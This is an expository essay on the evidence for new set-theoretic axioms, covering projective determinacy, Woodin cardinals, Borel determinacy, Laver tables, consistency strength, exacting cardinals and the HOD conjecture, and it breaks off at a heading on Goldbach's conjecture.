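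The next level was much harder. Martin reached it in 1978, but only by assuming an elementary embedding of some level Vλ+1 into itself that moves at least one set, an assumption very close to the embedding of V into itself that Kunen had proved impossible. In 1979 Hugh Woodin derived the whole of PD from still stronger assumptions. Those assumptions contradict the axiom of choice, by Kunen's result, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is now reason to think they are inconsistent even without it. Yet their consequences were what set theorists wanted, and nobody had noticed anything wrong. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, attractive consequences are weak evidence for an axiom without some independent reason to think it is consistent.

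By early 1984 Woodin had a derivation from an assumption that is not known to be inconsistent, though it was still stronger than Martin's. Later that year he showed that the existence of a supercompact cardinal, a much weaker assumption, implies that all projective sets are Lebesgue measurable. Woodin and Saharon Shelah then weakened the assumption further, showing that if there are n Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them, all projections at level n + 2 are Lebesgue measurable.

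As in 1965, a large cardinal was known to imply measurability but not yet known to imply determinacy. In 1985 Martin and John Steel proved that the same assumption makes all sets at level n + 1 determined, so infinitely many Woodin cardinals imply PD. Martin, Steel and Woodin showed that if there is also a measurable cardinal above all the Woodin cardinals, every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined. L(ℝ) is the universe built by starting from the real numbers and repeatedly adding definable sets.

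After the Martin–Steel theorem, anyone who had reasons to believe in Woodin cardinals had the same reasons to believe PD. The large cardinal axioms also gained all of PD's consequences for sets of real numbers, which are much closer to ordinary mathematics than the cardinals themselves. But each of these theorems has the form "if these cardinals exist, then these sets are determined". ZFC proves the conditional, so people who reject the cardinals can accept it too.

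### Expected patterns

Set theorists often cite the last row of the table as evidence for PD. In ZFC, uniformization holds for complements at level 1 and for projections at level 2. Under PD it continues to alternate between the two at higher levels, whereas under V = L it holds for projections at every level from 2 onward. Many set theorists find the alternating pattern a more natural continuation of the first two levels.

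Some mathematicians expected alternation before they had an axiom that implied it. In a 1967 talk, John Addison described both possibilities for a group of related properties that follow the same pattern. Some people hoped that measurable cardinals would extend the pattern of V = L to level 3. A larger group, which included Gödel, expected alternation. Within about a month, Addison, Martin and Yiannis Moschovakis had shown that determinacy implies alternation. In the printed version, Addison added a footnote calling the relevant paragraph "prophetic".

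Moschovakis had expected alternation because of a proof that nearly worked. One of the related properties says that we can rank the members of every set on a given side of a level by ordinals, in a suitably definable way. Suppose we can do this for complements at some level, and let B be one of these complements in the plane. To rank a point x in the projection of B, we take the smallest rank of any point of B above x. This gives the property for projections at the next level. The obvious way to carry it from projections to complements is to take the supremum of the ranks instead, but this proof has a gap that ZFC alone cannot fill, because the conclusion is false in L at level 3.

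Moschovakis thought the idea too natural to be completely wrong. In 1967 David Blackwell used infinite games to prove an old theorem of Luzin's about analytic sets, and his proof suggested how to repair the argument. To compare x with y, player I builds a point above x while player II builds a point above y, one number at a time. Then x ranks no higher than y if player II has a strategy for making player II's point rank at least as high as player I's. The comparison works because the game is determined.

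These are successes by Maddy's criteria because determinacy proved a conjecture and repaired a natural argument. But ZFC neither proves nor refutes the alternating pattern, so no one could check the axiom's answer independently. The pattern also depends partly on a convention. Maddy notes that the first switch appears only if the open sets count as level 0, and that this starting point works for infinite sequences of whole numbers but not for the real line.

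The general theorem can be checked at the bottom of the hierarchy. By this theorem, if the sets at one level are determined, then the ranking property passes from projections to the complements at the next level. At the lowest level, the theorem requires only the determinacy that Gale and Stewart proved in ZFC, and it gives a new and simpler proof that complements of analytic sets have the ranking property, which Luzin and Wacław Sierpiński had essentially established in 1923. The game method therefore gives the right answer where the answer is already known. Arguments from V = L do not specialize to the lowest level in this way, because they all depend on the definable well-ordering.

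### A prediction that ZFC later confirmed

Borel determinacy is the clearest test that a large cardinal axiom has passed in this area. Gale and Stewart had asked whether every Borel set is determined. Philip Wolfe proved the next case in 1955, and Davis proved the one after that in 1964. Jeffrey Paris went one step further in 1972, with a proof that Maddy calls "fiendishly complex". The Borel sets have uncountably many levels, so proving determinacy one level at a time could not have answered the whole question.

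Martin proved in 1970 that if a measurable cardinal exists, every analytic set is determined. Every Borel set is analytic, so the theorem also implies that every Borel set is determined if a measurable cardinal exists. In 1975 Martin published a proof that every Borel set is determined using only ZFC. The axiom that a measurable cardinal exists could have failed this test, because a ZFC proof that some Borel set is not determined would have implied that no measurable cardinal exists.

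The theorem also supports replacement, one of the standard axioms. Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that any proof of Borel determinacy must use replacement. As the previous section explained, this axiom is hard to justify from the idea that sets form in stages. Before Martin's proof, the best-known arguments for replacement from its consequences concerned results within set theory itself. Martin's proof showed that replacement also has a consequence for simple sets of real numbers.

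The test gives evidence that measurable cardinals are consistent, but it does not favour them over V = L. Suppose an axiom is consistent with ZFC and implies a statement that ZFC either proves or refutes. Then ZFC must prove the statement, since otherwise the axiom would contradict ZFC. So every axiom that is consistent with ZFC passes every test of this kind. V = L passes this one as well, because Borel determinacy is a theorem of ZFC.

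Still, the two axioms differed in how much they helped research. Martin used a measurable cardinal to reach the correct answer five years before the proof from ZFC, whereas V = L did not help anyone reach it sooner. Gödel meant this sort of success when he wrote of axioms that make theorems easier to find. Such success may be a sign that an axiom is true, or only that it is useful.

### Laver's algebra

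Another test involved a much stronger axiom, I3, which says that for some λ there is an elementary embedding of the single level Vλ into itself that moves some set. Kunen's proof does not rule this out. But in 1978 the leading set theorists Solovay, Reinhardt and Akihiro Kanamori wrote that axioms like this were probably inconsistent. They saw only "an inessential technical" difference between these axioms and what Kunen had refuted.

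If j and k are embeddings of Vλ into itself, we can apply j to k, piece by piece, and get another such embedding. Write this as j ⋆ k. Since j preserves truth, it preserves the fact that applying k to l gives k ⋆ l. It follows that

j ⋆ (k ⋆ l) = (j ⋆ k) ⋆ (j ⋆ l).

This is the left self-distributive law. It raises a question that has nothing to do with infinite sets. Given two expressions built from a single letter x and the operation ⋆, does the law force them to be equal? For example, one application of the law shows that x ⋆ (x ⋆ x) equals (x ⋆ x) ⋆ (x ⋆ x). A computer search will eventually find a derivation if the two expressions are equal, but it may run forever if they aren't, so we need some way to recognize that no derivation exists.

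In 1992 Richard Laver published a method for deciding all such questions, but the proof that it works assumed I3. The crucial step was to show that the law never forces an expression a to equal a longer one that starts from a, such as (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c. Laver proved that this never happens among the embeddings, which obey the law, so the law cannot force it. Patrick Dehornoy then proved the same fact using braids, without assuming any large cardinal.

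In one respect this was a more demanding test than Borel determinacy. If the law did force such an equation, anyone could check a finite derivation of it by hand, and I3 would have been refuted. I3 instead led to a correct new result in finite algebra, even though experts had suspected the axiom was inconsistent.

A related prediction has not yet been proved from ZFC. It concerns the Laver tables, which are finite algebras on the numbers from 1 to N, where N is a power of 2 (Aguilera and Iannella, 2026, *Non-dyadic Laver algebras*). The last row of each table lists the numbers in order. In every other row, a ⋆ 1 = a + 1, and each later entry comes from the one before it by the rule a ⋆ (b + 1) = (a ⋆ b) ⋆ (a + 1). In these rows, every entry in row a is larger than a, so we can fill in the table from the bottom up. The table for N = 4 is as follows.

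| ⋆ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For example, 3 ⋆ 2 = (3 ⋆ 1) ⋆ 4 = 4 ⋆ 4 = 4. The first row repeats the block 2, 4, so its period is 2. The period reaches 4 in the table with 8 elements, 8 in the table with 32, and 16 in the table with 512. The question is whether the period grows without limit as the tables get larger.

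I3 implies that it does. A single embedding j generates a family of embeddings. Qi (2025) recalls in *Notes on Laver Tables* that their critical points, the first ordinals that they move, form an infinite increasing sequence γ0, γ1, γ2 and so on. Laver proved that cutting the embeddings off at γn gives exactly the table with 2ⁿ elements. *A free two-generated left distributive algebra of elementary embeddings* (2025) uses this theorem to turn facts about embeddings into facts about finite tables. The period of the first row in the table with 2ⁿ elements is 2ᵐ, where m is the smallest number for which j(γm) is at least γn. For any k, j(γk) is itself a member of the sequence, so γn is larger than it once n is large enough, and the period is then more than 2ᵏ. The periods therefore have no upper limit.

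According to Qi, nobody had found a proof of this in ZFC as of July 2026. But a proof does not need the full strength of I3. *Laver tables and combinatorics* (2018) explains that the periods grow without limit if and only if a certain infinite algebra built from the tables satisfies only the equations that follow from the self-distributive law. *Generalizations of Laver tables* (2018) points out that the algebra has this property if there is an n-huge cardinal for every n. That assumption is somewhat weaker than I3 but far stronger than the existence of a supercompact cardinal.

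Calculation is no help. Randall Dougherty showed that if the period ever exceeds 16, it first does so in a table with 2ⁿ elements, where n is greater than

Ack(9, Ack(8, Ack(8, 254))).

Here Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Qi has shown that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that the periods grow without limit. The waiting times for the period to reach each new value eventually outgrow every computable function that PA can prove is defined for all inputs. A team at Peking University has formalized the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Qi's result does not show that ZFC is too weak to prove that the periods grow without limit, because ZFC is much stronger than PA.

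Someone may still prove the prediction in ZFC, as Dehornoy did with the earlier result, or prove that the period stops at 16, which would show that I3 is false.

### Which consequences count in an axiom's favour

ZFC leaves most of PD's consequences for projective sets open, so they cannot serve as tests of this kind. Set theorists call it good that projective sets are measurable and bad that V = L gives a definable well-ordering of the reals, but someone who accepts V = L could call the well-ordering a discovery. The argument is circular if the only reason to call a consequence good is that one already prefers the kind of universe PD describes. Maddy grants that the judgment against V = L is open to debate.

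One reply is that PD extends a pattern that begins in ZFC. ZFC proves that all analytic sets are measurable, and PD extends this to every level of the projective hierarchy, while under V = L it fails at the level just above the analytic sets. But the pattern has to stop somewhere, because the axiom of choice implies that some sets of reals are not measurable, and ZFC does not determine how complicated those sets must be.

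Koellner offers a better reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mathematicians disagree about which statements are self-evident, but they often agree that one statement is more evident than another. One of his examples is the Hydra game, in which Hercules cuts heads off a branching monster that grows many new ones after each cut. It is a theorem that Hercules always wins. People who watch a simulation see the monster grow enormously and do not expect this result, so they want a proof. He contrasts this theorem with the statement that a certain ordinal, ε0, is well-ordered. This ordinal is the limit of ω, ω to the power ω, and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Koellner says that people who grasp what ε0 is accept the statement without looking for something more basic to derive it from. The two statements are closely related in strength, but the Hydra theorem plainly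 needs support from the statement about ε0.

Koellner uses this ordering to explain Parsons's notion of intrinsic plausibility from the previous section. A statement is intrinsically plausible if it ranks among the more evident ones. An axiom gains support when it implies such statements, and more support if no rival axiom implies them. The condition about rivals corresponds to Russell's requirement that there be no equally plausible alternative. Woodin later made substantial progress towards meeting this requirement by deriving determinacy in L(ℝ) from some of its own consequences.

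His example for determinacy comes from a theorem of Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski, who used the axiom of choice to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and move them to form a ball twice the size. The pieces cannot all be Lebesgue measurable, because moving a measurable piece does not change its volume. It is plausible that no one could do this with pieces as simple as the projections at level 2. ZFC cannot prove that claim, but PD implies it. People can find the claim plausible without having heard of determinacy, so using it as evidence for PD is not circular.

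This evidence is weaker than Russell's, though. Koellner himself points out that it might once have seemed just as plausible that no pieces of any kind could double a ball, or that no continuous curve could fill a square. Mathematicians disproved both, and in the first case they gave up the plausible statement and kept the axiom of choice. But nobody would keep an axiom that implied that 2 + 2 is not 4.

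Koellner also considers the worry that judgments about what is more evident only reflect mathematical training. He answers it by asking what people outside the subject would say about examples like the Hydra. That answer works fairly well for the doubled ball, which anyone can picture, but much less well for the alternating pattern of uniformization, since few people have any opinion about it unless they have studied projective sets.

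## Evidence from agreement between independent principles

Set theorists sometimes propose two principles for unrelated reasons and later discover a theorem that connects them. This kind of evidence depends less on which consequences people find plausible. There are two large-scale examples. Theories from different fields seem to form a single line when ranked by consistency strength, and many strong principles imply that every set of reals in L(ℝ), the universe built up from the real numbers, is determined. In science, agreement between independent measurements suggests that what they measure is real. Whether agreement is equally strong evidence in set theory depends on how independent the principles are, and on whether the methods used to compare them could have revealed disagreement.

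### A single line of theories

Large cardinals came from several parts of mathematics. Hamkins gives the examples of measurable cardinals, which came from measure theory, Ramsey cardinals, which came from problems about colouring graphs, and strongly compact cardinals, which came from the logic of infinitely long formulas. Yet given two familiar large cardinal axioms, one can usually prove that the other is consistent. The set theorist John Steel conjectured that something similar holds for all natural theories. Meadows (2025), in *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*, divides the conjecture into parts, of which two matter most:

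- every natural theory extending ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus some large cardinal axiom;
- apart from ties, consistency strength puts the natural theories in a well-ordered line, so any two are comparable and no infinite sequence of them gets weaker for ever.

Steel counts theories as natural if set theorists have considered them "because they had some set-theoretic idea behind them". Neither "natural theory" nor "large cardinal" has a precise definition, so the evidence for the thesis can only be a list of cases.

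Meadows points out that the second claim more or less follows from the first, because large cardinal axioms are usually easy to compare. For example, a measurable cardinal is inaccessible, and every Woodin cardinal has measurable cardinals below it. The first claim, that statements with no mention of large cardinals have the same strength as large cardinal axioms, is the surprising one.

Set theorists match a statement with a large cardinal axiom in two steps. First, they take a model containing the large cardinal and make the statement true by forcing, which enlarges the model. Then they take a model in which the statement is true and find an inner model of it that contains the large cardinal. An inner model is a class within the original model that contains all of its ordinals and satisfies the axioms of ZFC. Gödel's L is the smallest inner model.

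### Projective measurability and an inaccessible cardinal

The claim that all projective sets are Lebesgue measurable has exactly the strength of an inaccessible cardinal, a match mentioned in the first section. To prove one direction in 1965, Solovay started from a model with an inaccessible cardinal κ. He then used forcing to add, for each ordinal below κ, a pairing of its members with whole numbers. These pairings make all those ordinals countable, and κ becomes the first uncountable cardinal.

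1. Let A be a projective set in the enlarged model. A has a definition that mentions some real number a, and a already belongs to a model M from an intermediate stage of the forcing.
2. Since κ is inaccessible, M has fewer than κ real numbers, and the rest of the forcing makes them countable. So M can describe only countably many Borel sets of measure zero, and together these still have measure zero. Call a real number random if it lies outside all of them.
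3. Solovay showed that there is a Borel set B, which M can already describe, such that a random real belongs to A exactly when it belongs to B. So A and B differ only on a set of measure zero, and A is measurable.

Shelah proved the other direction in 1984. He showed that if all projective sets are measurable, then the first uncountable cardinal, ω1, is inaccessible in L, although it is not inaccessible in V. If ω1 were not inaccessible in L, it would be the next cardinal in L after some smaller λ. Since λ is countable in V, a single real number a can encode a list of its members. The universe L[a], built like L but with a included, then has the same first uncountable cardinal as V, so it contains uncountably many real numbers, and it has a definable well-ordering of them. Shelah used these facts to construct a projective set that is not measurable, which contradicts the assumption. The argument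 is harder than the one under V = L, because the real numbers in L[a] may form a set of measure zero.

This strength is not apparent from the wording of the statement. A set has the property of Baire if it differs from some open set only by a meagre set, the topological counterpart of a set of measure zero. Mathematicians had long studied this property alongside measurability, and under determinacy the projective sets have both. But Shelah also proved that ZFC plus the claim that all projective sets have the property of Baire is no stronger than ZFC.

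Set theorists also use large cardinals to compare statements from different fields. They match each statement with a large cardinal axiom and then compare the axioms. According to Koellner's entry on large cardinals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is often the only known way to compare two such statements.

### What the line could be evidence for

Koellner grants that a theory's place in the line is no reason to think it is true, since the line includes theories that contradict each other. For example, ZFC with V = L and an inaccessible cardinal comes below ZFC with a measurable cardinal, which contradicts V = L. Large cardinal axioms have a special role as the standard of comparison, but Koellner says it is unclear whether this role could support a case for them.

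Meadows concludes more modestly from the matches that natural theories do not contradict each other about whole numbers. Neither forcing nor passing to an inner model changes which arithmetical statements are true. Suppose S and T are natural theories, each matched with a large cardinal axiom by these methods, and T's axiom is the stronger. If T does not prove some arithmetical statement, then the statement is false in some model of T. That model has an inner model that satisfies T's large cardinal axiom, which contains a model of S's axiom, and forcing over that gives a model of S. The statement is still false there, so S does not prove it either. T therefore proves every arithmetical statement that S proves. The argument extends to some statements about real numbers, and to more of them as the theories get stronger. So natural theories that disagree about projective sets can still be relied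 on to agree about arithmetic.

Hamkins uses the same fact to argue that the apparent linear order may be an illusion. To show that S and T are incomparable, one needs a model in which Con(S) is true and Con(T) is false, and another in which the reverse holds. Con(S) and Con(T) are arithmetical statements, so the two models must disagree about arithmetic. Forcing and inner models never produce such a disagreement. Set theorists who rely on these two methods would therefore find no incomparable theories even if there were many, which Hamkins calls confirmation bias.

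He gives other reasons for doubt. Set theorists created many large cardinal axioms by strengthening earlier ones, so we would expect those to form a line. Rather few of the matched statements come from outside logic and set theory. Some basic comparisons also remain open, such as how the strength of one supercompact cardinal compares with that of two strongly compact cardinals.

The argument about methods weakens only part of the evidence, because it explains the lack of counterexamples but not the successful matches. Shelah might have found that projective measurability needed no large cardinal, as he did for the property of Baire, or that its strength fell between those of the known axioms. Hamkins accepts the matches but thinks there are too few to establish a general pattern.

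### Theories that do not line up

Hamkins also constructs theories that do not fit into a linear order of consistency strength, and argues that they are natural, or nearly so. Let T be ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. One of his constructions uses a program that searches for a proof in T that its own outputs do not exactly match some finite table. If it finds one, it then produces exactly the outputs in that table.

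If T is consistent, the program never finds such a proof. If it did, T would also prove, by calculation, that the program matched the table, and so T would contradict itself. The program therefore actually runs for ever on every input. But T is consistent with the program matching any particular table, so T has models in which the program halts on input 1 but not on input 2, and others in which the reverse holds. The running time in such a model counts as finite within the model but is greater than every genuine whole number.

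Let Aₙ be the axiom that the number of inaccessible cardinals is at least the program's running time on input n. If the program never halts on n, Aₙ requires infinitely many inaccessibles. In a model where the program halts only on input 1, A₁ requires a number of inaccessibles that is finite in the model's sense, while A₂ requires infinitely many. Hamkins uses this to build a model of ZFC in which A₁ is consistent with ZFC and A₂ is not. Exchanging the inputs gives the opposite result, so the two axioms are incomparable in consistency strength.

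A second construction lists the axioms of ZFC cautiously, one at a time, stopping if the axioms listed so far prove that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC plus Con(ZFC) is consistent, the list never stops and contains every axiom of ZFC. Even so, the theory defined by this list has lower consistency strength than ZFC. There are models in which ZFC is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. In those models the list stops early, and ZFC proves that each finite part of itself is consistent. Increasingly cautious lists give an infinite descending sequence of consistency strengths.

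Meadows doubts that these theories are natural, because the program never actually halts, so A₁ and A₂ require the same thing and differ only in models with spurious whole numbers. Hamkins had anticipated this objection. He argued that a model in which a consistent theory appears inconsistent must contain spurious numbers, so every comparison of consistency strength depends on such models. Meadows also quotes Steel against the cautious listing. Steel says that if set theorists found a proof of ZFC's inconsistency, they would try to work out which ideas had gone wrong and retreat further, rather than simply keep the axioms listed so far.

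Meadows does not think his objections are decisive, and admits that defenders of the thesis need only cast doubt on whether an example is natural. Hamkins recommends replacing the word "natural" with a precise condition and proving that all theories that meet it are comparable. Computability theorists have made more progress with a similar problem. They rank sets of whole numbers by how hard the sets are to compute. That ordering is chaotic in general but tidy for the sets that mathematicians usually meet, and Martin proposed a precise conjecture to explain why.

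### Could anything refute the thesis?

Meadows imagines a counterexample that set theorists would have to accept, though nothing like it has happened. A topologist introduces an axiom to solve problems in topology, and other mathematicians use it successfully for decades. Set theorists cannot derive its consistency from any large cardinal axiom, and eventually someone proves that this can never be done with forcing and inner models.

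Meadows also proves that one version of the thesis is true, whether or not the theories are natural. A transitive model is a set model that contains every member of its members and interprets membership as real membership, so its whole numbers are the standard ones. Meadows ranks S at or below T if every transitive model of ZFC that contains a transitive model of T also contains a transitive model of S. Any two theories that extend ZFC are comparable in this sense, as long as a machine can list their axioms.

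1. Suppose S and T are not comparable. Then some transitive model M of ZFC contains a transitive model of T but none of S, and another such model N contains one of S but none of T.
2. By a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, we can replace M and N by their versions of L without changing these facts. Each is then an initial part of the construction of L.
3. One of these parts includes the other. If N's includes M's, then N also contains M's transitive model of T, which is a contradiction. The other case is the same with S and T exchanged.

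This theorem does not apply to Hamkins's examples because his comparisons must be provable in ZFC, and there are still incomparable theories even if "consistent" is replaced by "has a transitive model".

The theorem makes the line less impressive. Meadows's version ranks theories that have transitive models by the height of their shortest one. These heights are ordinals, which are always well-ordered, so a line of this kind would appear whatever theories people proposed. It is therefore not a sign that the theories describe the same reality. But the theorem does not explain why so many statements match a large cardinal that someone had already defined.

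### Recovering determinacy from its consequences

The second kind of agreement concerns more than consistency, because here one statement implies another outright. As the previous section explained, infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them imply that every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined. This determinacy has many consequences for sets in L(ℝ), and Woodin showed that a few of them are enough to recover it. Koellner's entry on determinacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem:

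*Assume that all sets of reals in L(ℝ) are Lebesgue measurable and have the property of Baire, and that Σ²₁-uniformization holds in L(ℝ). Then all sets of reals in L(ℝ) are determined.*

A set is Σ²₁ if it has a definition that begins "there is a set of real numbers such that" and then quantifies only over real numbers. Σ²₁-uniformization means that every Σ²₁ set in the plane has a Σ²₁ subset containing exactly one point on each vertical line that meets the original set.

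Any rival axiom that has all three consequences also implies determinacy. Koellner contrasts this with physics, where nobody could hope to show that only one theory has the right observable consequences.

But the three assumptions do not contribute equally. In Solovay's model, which needs only an inaccessible cardinal, every set of reals in L(ℝ) is measurable and has the property of Baire. Determinacy in L(ℝ) has the strength of infinitely many Woodin cardinals. The additional strength therefore comes from uniformization, the assumption that people outside set theory are least likely to have an opinion about. Someone who doubts this form of uniformization can accept Woodin's theorem and still reject determinacy.

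A second recovery theorem does not rely on uniformization. If there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, forcing cannot change which sentences are true in L(ℝ). Woodin proved a converse. If there are inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal, and forcing cannot change which sentences are true in L(ℝ), then all sets of reals in L(ℝ) are determined. Forcing is the main method for proving independence, so an axiom with this effect rules out that method for a large class of questions. This is clearly useful, but it supports the truth of determinacy only if the facts about L(ℝ) ought to be stable in this way.

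Woodin also found that PD is equivalent to the claim that, for every n, there is an inner model of a well-understood kind that contains n Woodin cardinals. Anyone who accepts PD must therefore accept that Woodin cardinals exist in these inner models, though not necessarily in V. Determinacy came from the study of games and Woodin cardinals from the study of elementary embeddings, and the equivalence was not built into either definition.

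### Determinacy from incompatible principles

Other strong principles imply determinacy in L(ℝ) even though they have no obvious connection with games. Steel proved this for the proper forcing axiom. Roughly, the axiom is that, for every forcing construction in a wide class and any ω1 of the conditions that the construction would satisfy, V already contains an object meeting those conditions. Woodin proved the same result for a principle about subsets of ω1. Under this principle, there is a suitable notion of negligibility and a family of only ω1 non-negligible sets such that every non-negligible set contains one of them, apart from a negligible part.

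The two principles contradict each other, so at most one is true, but each implies determinacy. The probability of determinacy is therefore at least the sum of the two principles' probabilities. Someone who is unsure which principle to accept can thus be more confident of determinacy than of either principle. But if both principles are improbable, the sum may still be small.

Koellner goes further and suggests that determinacy in L(ℝ) follows from every natural theory that is strong enough. The proofs of the known cases use core model induction, which works upwards through L(ℝ), showing at each stage that there are inner models with the Woodin cardinals needed for the next. Because this method has worked for so many principles, Koellner expects it to keep working.

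Whether it does depends again on which theories count as natural. Adding to ZFC with V = L the arithmetical statement that ZFC with a supercompact cardinal is consistent gives a theory with greater consistency strength than ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals. Yet this theory refutes determinacy, because V = L does. Steel rejects theories that assume only the consistency of large cardinals, a move he calls the "instrumentalist dodge". He thinks the cardinals should exist. Hamkins replies that consistency statements of this sort appear as hypotheses in perhaps hundreds of published theorems, which ought to make them natural by Steel's own standard. Someone who accepts V = L can therefore explain all the successes of large cardinals by saying that the axioms are consistent but false. Excluding that view as unnatural assumes part of what the agreement was supposed to show.

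### Exacting cardinals

*Large Cardinals, Structural Reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2025) defines two new kinds of large cardinal, exacting and ultraexacting, which are the most recent challenge to the orderly picture. Their definitions weaken an axiom that provides elementary embeddings of whole levels Vα into themselves, which contradicts the axiom of choice. For an exacting cardinal λ, the embedding into Vα need only be defined on a part of Vα that satisfies the same statements as Vα and contains λ and every member of Vλ. The embedding leaves λ fixed but moves some smaller ordinals. Starting with the first ordinal moved and applying the embedding repeatedly gives a sequence whose limit is λ. For λ to be ultraexacting, the part must also contain the embedding's restriction to Vλ.

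Aguilera and colleagues prove that if ZFC, which includes the axiom of choice, is consistent with a better-known axiom called I0, then it is also consistent with the existence of an ultraexacting cardinal. I0 is the axiom that, for some λ, there is an elementary embedding of L(Vλ+1) into itself whose critical point is below λ. Here L(Vλ+1) is the universe built from Vλ+1 in the way that L(ℝ) is built from the real numbers. Woodin introduced I0 in 1984, and it is among the strongest axioms that set theorists study alongside choice.

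Adding a smaller kind of large cardinal to a theory usually makes little difference to its strength. But if an ultraexacting cardinal lies below a measurable cardinal, one can prove the consistency of ZFC with I0 embeddings for arbitrarily large λ. A measurable cardinal is far weaker than I0 by itself, yet adding one above an ultraexacting cardinal raises the theory's strength from at most that of I0 to well above it. This is consistent with a linear ordering of theories by consistency strength, but it undermines the expectation that a combination is about as strong as its strongest part.

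The existence of an exacting cardinal also implies that V is not HOD, whereas every traditional large cardinal axiom is compatible with V = HOD. A set is ordinal definable if some formula defines it using only ordinals as parameters. HOD is the class of sets that are ordinal definable and whose members, members of members and so on are too. It is an inner model, usually much larger than L.

### The HOD conjecture and Ultimate-L

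Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is larger than a supercompact cardinal, then V must be either very close to HOD or very far from it. To state the theorem, call an infinite cardinal singular if it is the limit of a shorter sequence of smaller ordinals, and regular otherwise. If κ is extendible, exactly one of these is true:

- every singular cardinal λ above κ is also singular in HOD, and HOD identifies the next cardinal after λ correctly;
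- every regular cardinal above κ is measurable in HOD, in a particularly strong sense.

A similar theorem shows that V is either close to L or far from it, and large cardinals imply that it is far. The traditional large cardinals are not known to rule out either possibility for HOD. Woodin's HOD conjecture is that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that V is close to HOD.

A finite proof will confirm the conjecture if it is true. If it is false, then ZFC with an extendible cardinal is consistent with V being far from HOD. To refute the conjecture, one would have to prove that consistency statement in a stronger theory and give reasons for thinking the stronger theory is consistent.

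The conjecture matters because of Woodin's search for an inner model called Ultimate-L. Set theorists have built inner models that resemble L for many large cardinals, usually with a new construction for each new cardinal. Woodin discovered that this process could end at a supercompact cardinal, because a suitable inner model for one would also inherit the stronger cardinals that exist in V. He proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, such a model exists inside HOD exactly when V is close to HOD. Success would also help with the matches described earlier. The proper forcing axiom is consistent if a supercompact cardinal is, and most set theorists expect the converse, but no inner model construction reaches that far yet.

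Aguilera and colleagues show that if ZFC is consistent with an extendible cardinal below an exacting cardinal, then V can be far from HOD, and both the HOD conjecture and Woodin's related conjecture about Ultimate-L are false. Each cardinal is consistent with ZFC if I0 is, but this does not show that the two are consistent together. The only proof so far that they are starts from a theory without the axiom of choice. That theory includes a supercompact cardinal and an embedding of V into itself of the kind that Kunen ruled out in ZFC. Aguilera and colleagues suspect that a much weaker theory would not be enough.

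"Large Cardinals, Structural Reflection, and the HOD Conjecture" argues that exacting and ultraexacting cardinals are well motivated because several different ideas lead to them. Exacting cardinals can be defined by weakening axioms that contradict the axiom of choice or by strengthening an older property called Jónssonness, and ultraexacting cardinals are also equivalent to a form of structural reflection. Agreement of this kind also supports determinacy, but it gives little assurance of consistency. If one of several equivalent definitions is inconsistent, they all are, and some natural-looking reflection principles have turned out to be contradictory.

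Woodin is not persuaded and still expects V to be close to HOD. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (June 2025), he had earlier considered an axiom equivalent to the existence of ultraexacting cardinals but set it aside because he thought it was inconsistent with ZFC. Gabriel Goldberg, who also works on these questions, warned that assumptions about such large infinities often fail unexpectedly and said refuting the conjecture would take much more evidence.

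Aguilera and colleagues answer that a contradiction between exacting and extendible cardinals would be just as disruptive. Set theorists would then have two well-motivated axioms, each consistent with ZFC if I0 is, that could not both be true.

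## How statements believed without proof have turned out

Nobody can check whether exacting or extendible cardinals exist, so it is hard to tell how well set theorists judge axioms. But mathematicians make similar judgements about conjectures, and a later proof sometimes shows whether they were right. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) collects passages in which mathematicians call the evidence for an unproved statement strong, massive or overwhelming. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures, some in the way experts had expected and others not.

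### When every checked case is small

The simplest evidence for a statement about all whole numbers is that it holds in every case anyone has checked. Philosophers call reasoning from such evidence enumerative induction. Its weakness is size bias. The checked cases all lie near the beginning of the number sequence, and a number's position in the sequence can affect how it behaves, whereas in ordinary induction one place or time is as good as another. Frege made this objection in 1884.

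The best-known warning concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. Near a large number t, about one in every ln t numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Integrating 1/ln t from 0 to x therefore gives an estimate of π(x), called li(x). There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to 10¹², and li(x) is too high by about 38,263. It is too high for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The first time is no later than about x = 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

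The pattern arises because li(x) estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, with smaller contributions from higher powers. It therefore exceeds the number of primes alone by about √x/ln x. The exceptions arise from a second error, which rises and falls like a sum of waves. Littlewood showed that this error infinitely often exceeds the first, in both directions, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to ln ln ln x. But this triple logarithm grows very slowly, and is only about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶.

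The Mertens conjecture failed in a similar way. It concerns a total, M(x), taken over the whole numbers up to x that have no repeated prime factor. Each number with an even number of prime factors contributes +1, and each with an odd number contributes −1. For example, M(10) = −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens calculated the totals up to 10,000 and conjectured that M(x) lies strictly between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶, and from 200 to that limit the total never reaches 0.6√x. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06√x infinitely often. M(x)/√x can be written as a sum of waves, and they showed that the waves must sometimes peak nearly together, without finding a particular x where this happens.

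Number theorists already had reasons to doubt this conjecture. If the +1s and −1s behaved like coin tosses, their total would exceed √x infinitely often. In 1942 Albert Ingham also showed that the conjecture could be true only if the frequencies of the waves satisfied exact numerical relations, and nobody knew of any reason why they would. These theoretical arguments turned out to be a better guide than the calculations.

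### Goldbach's conjecture

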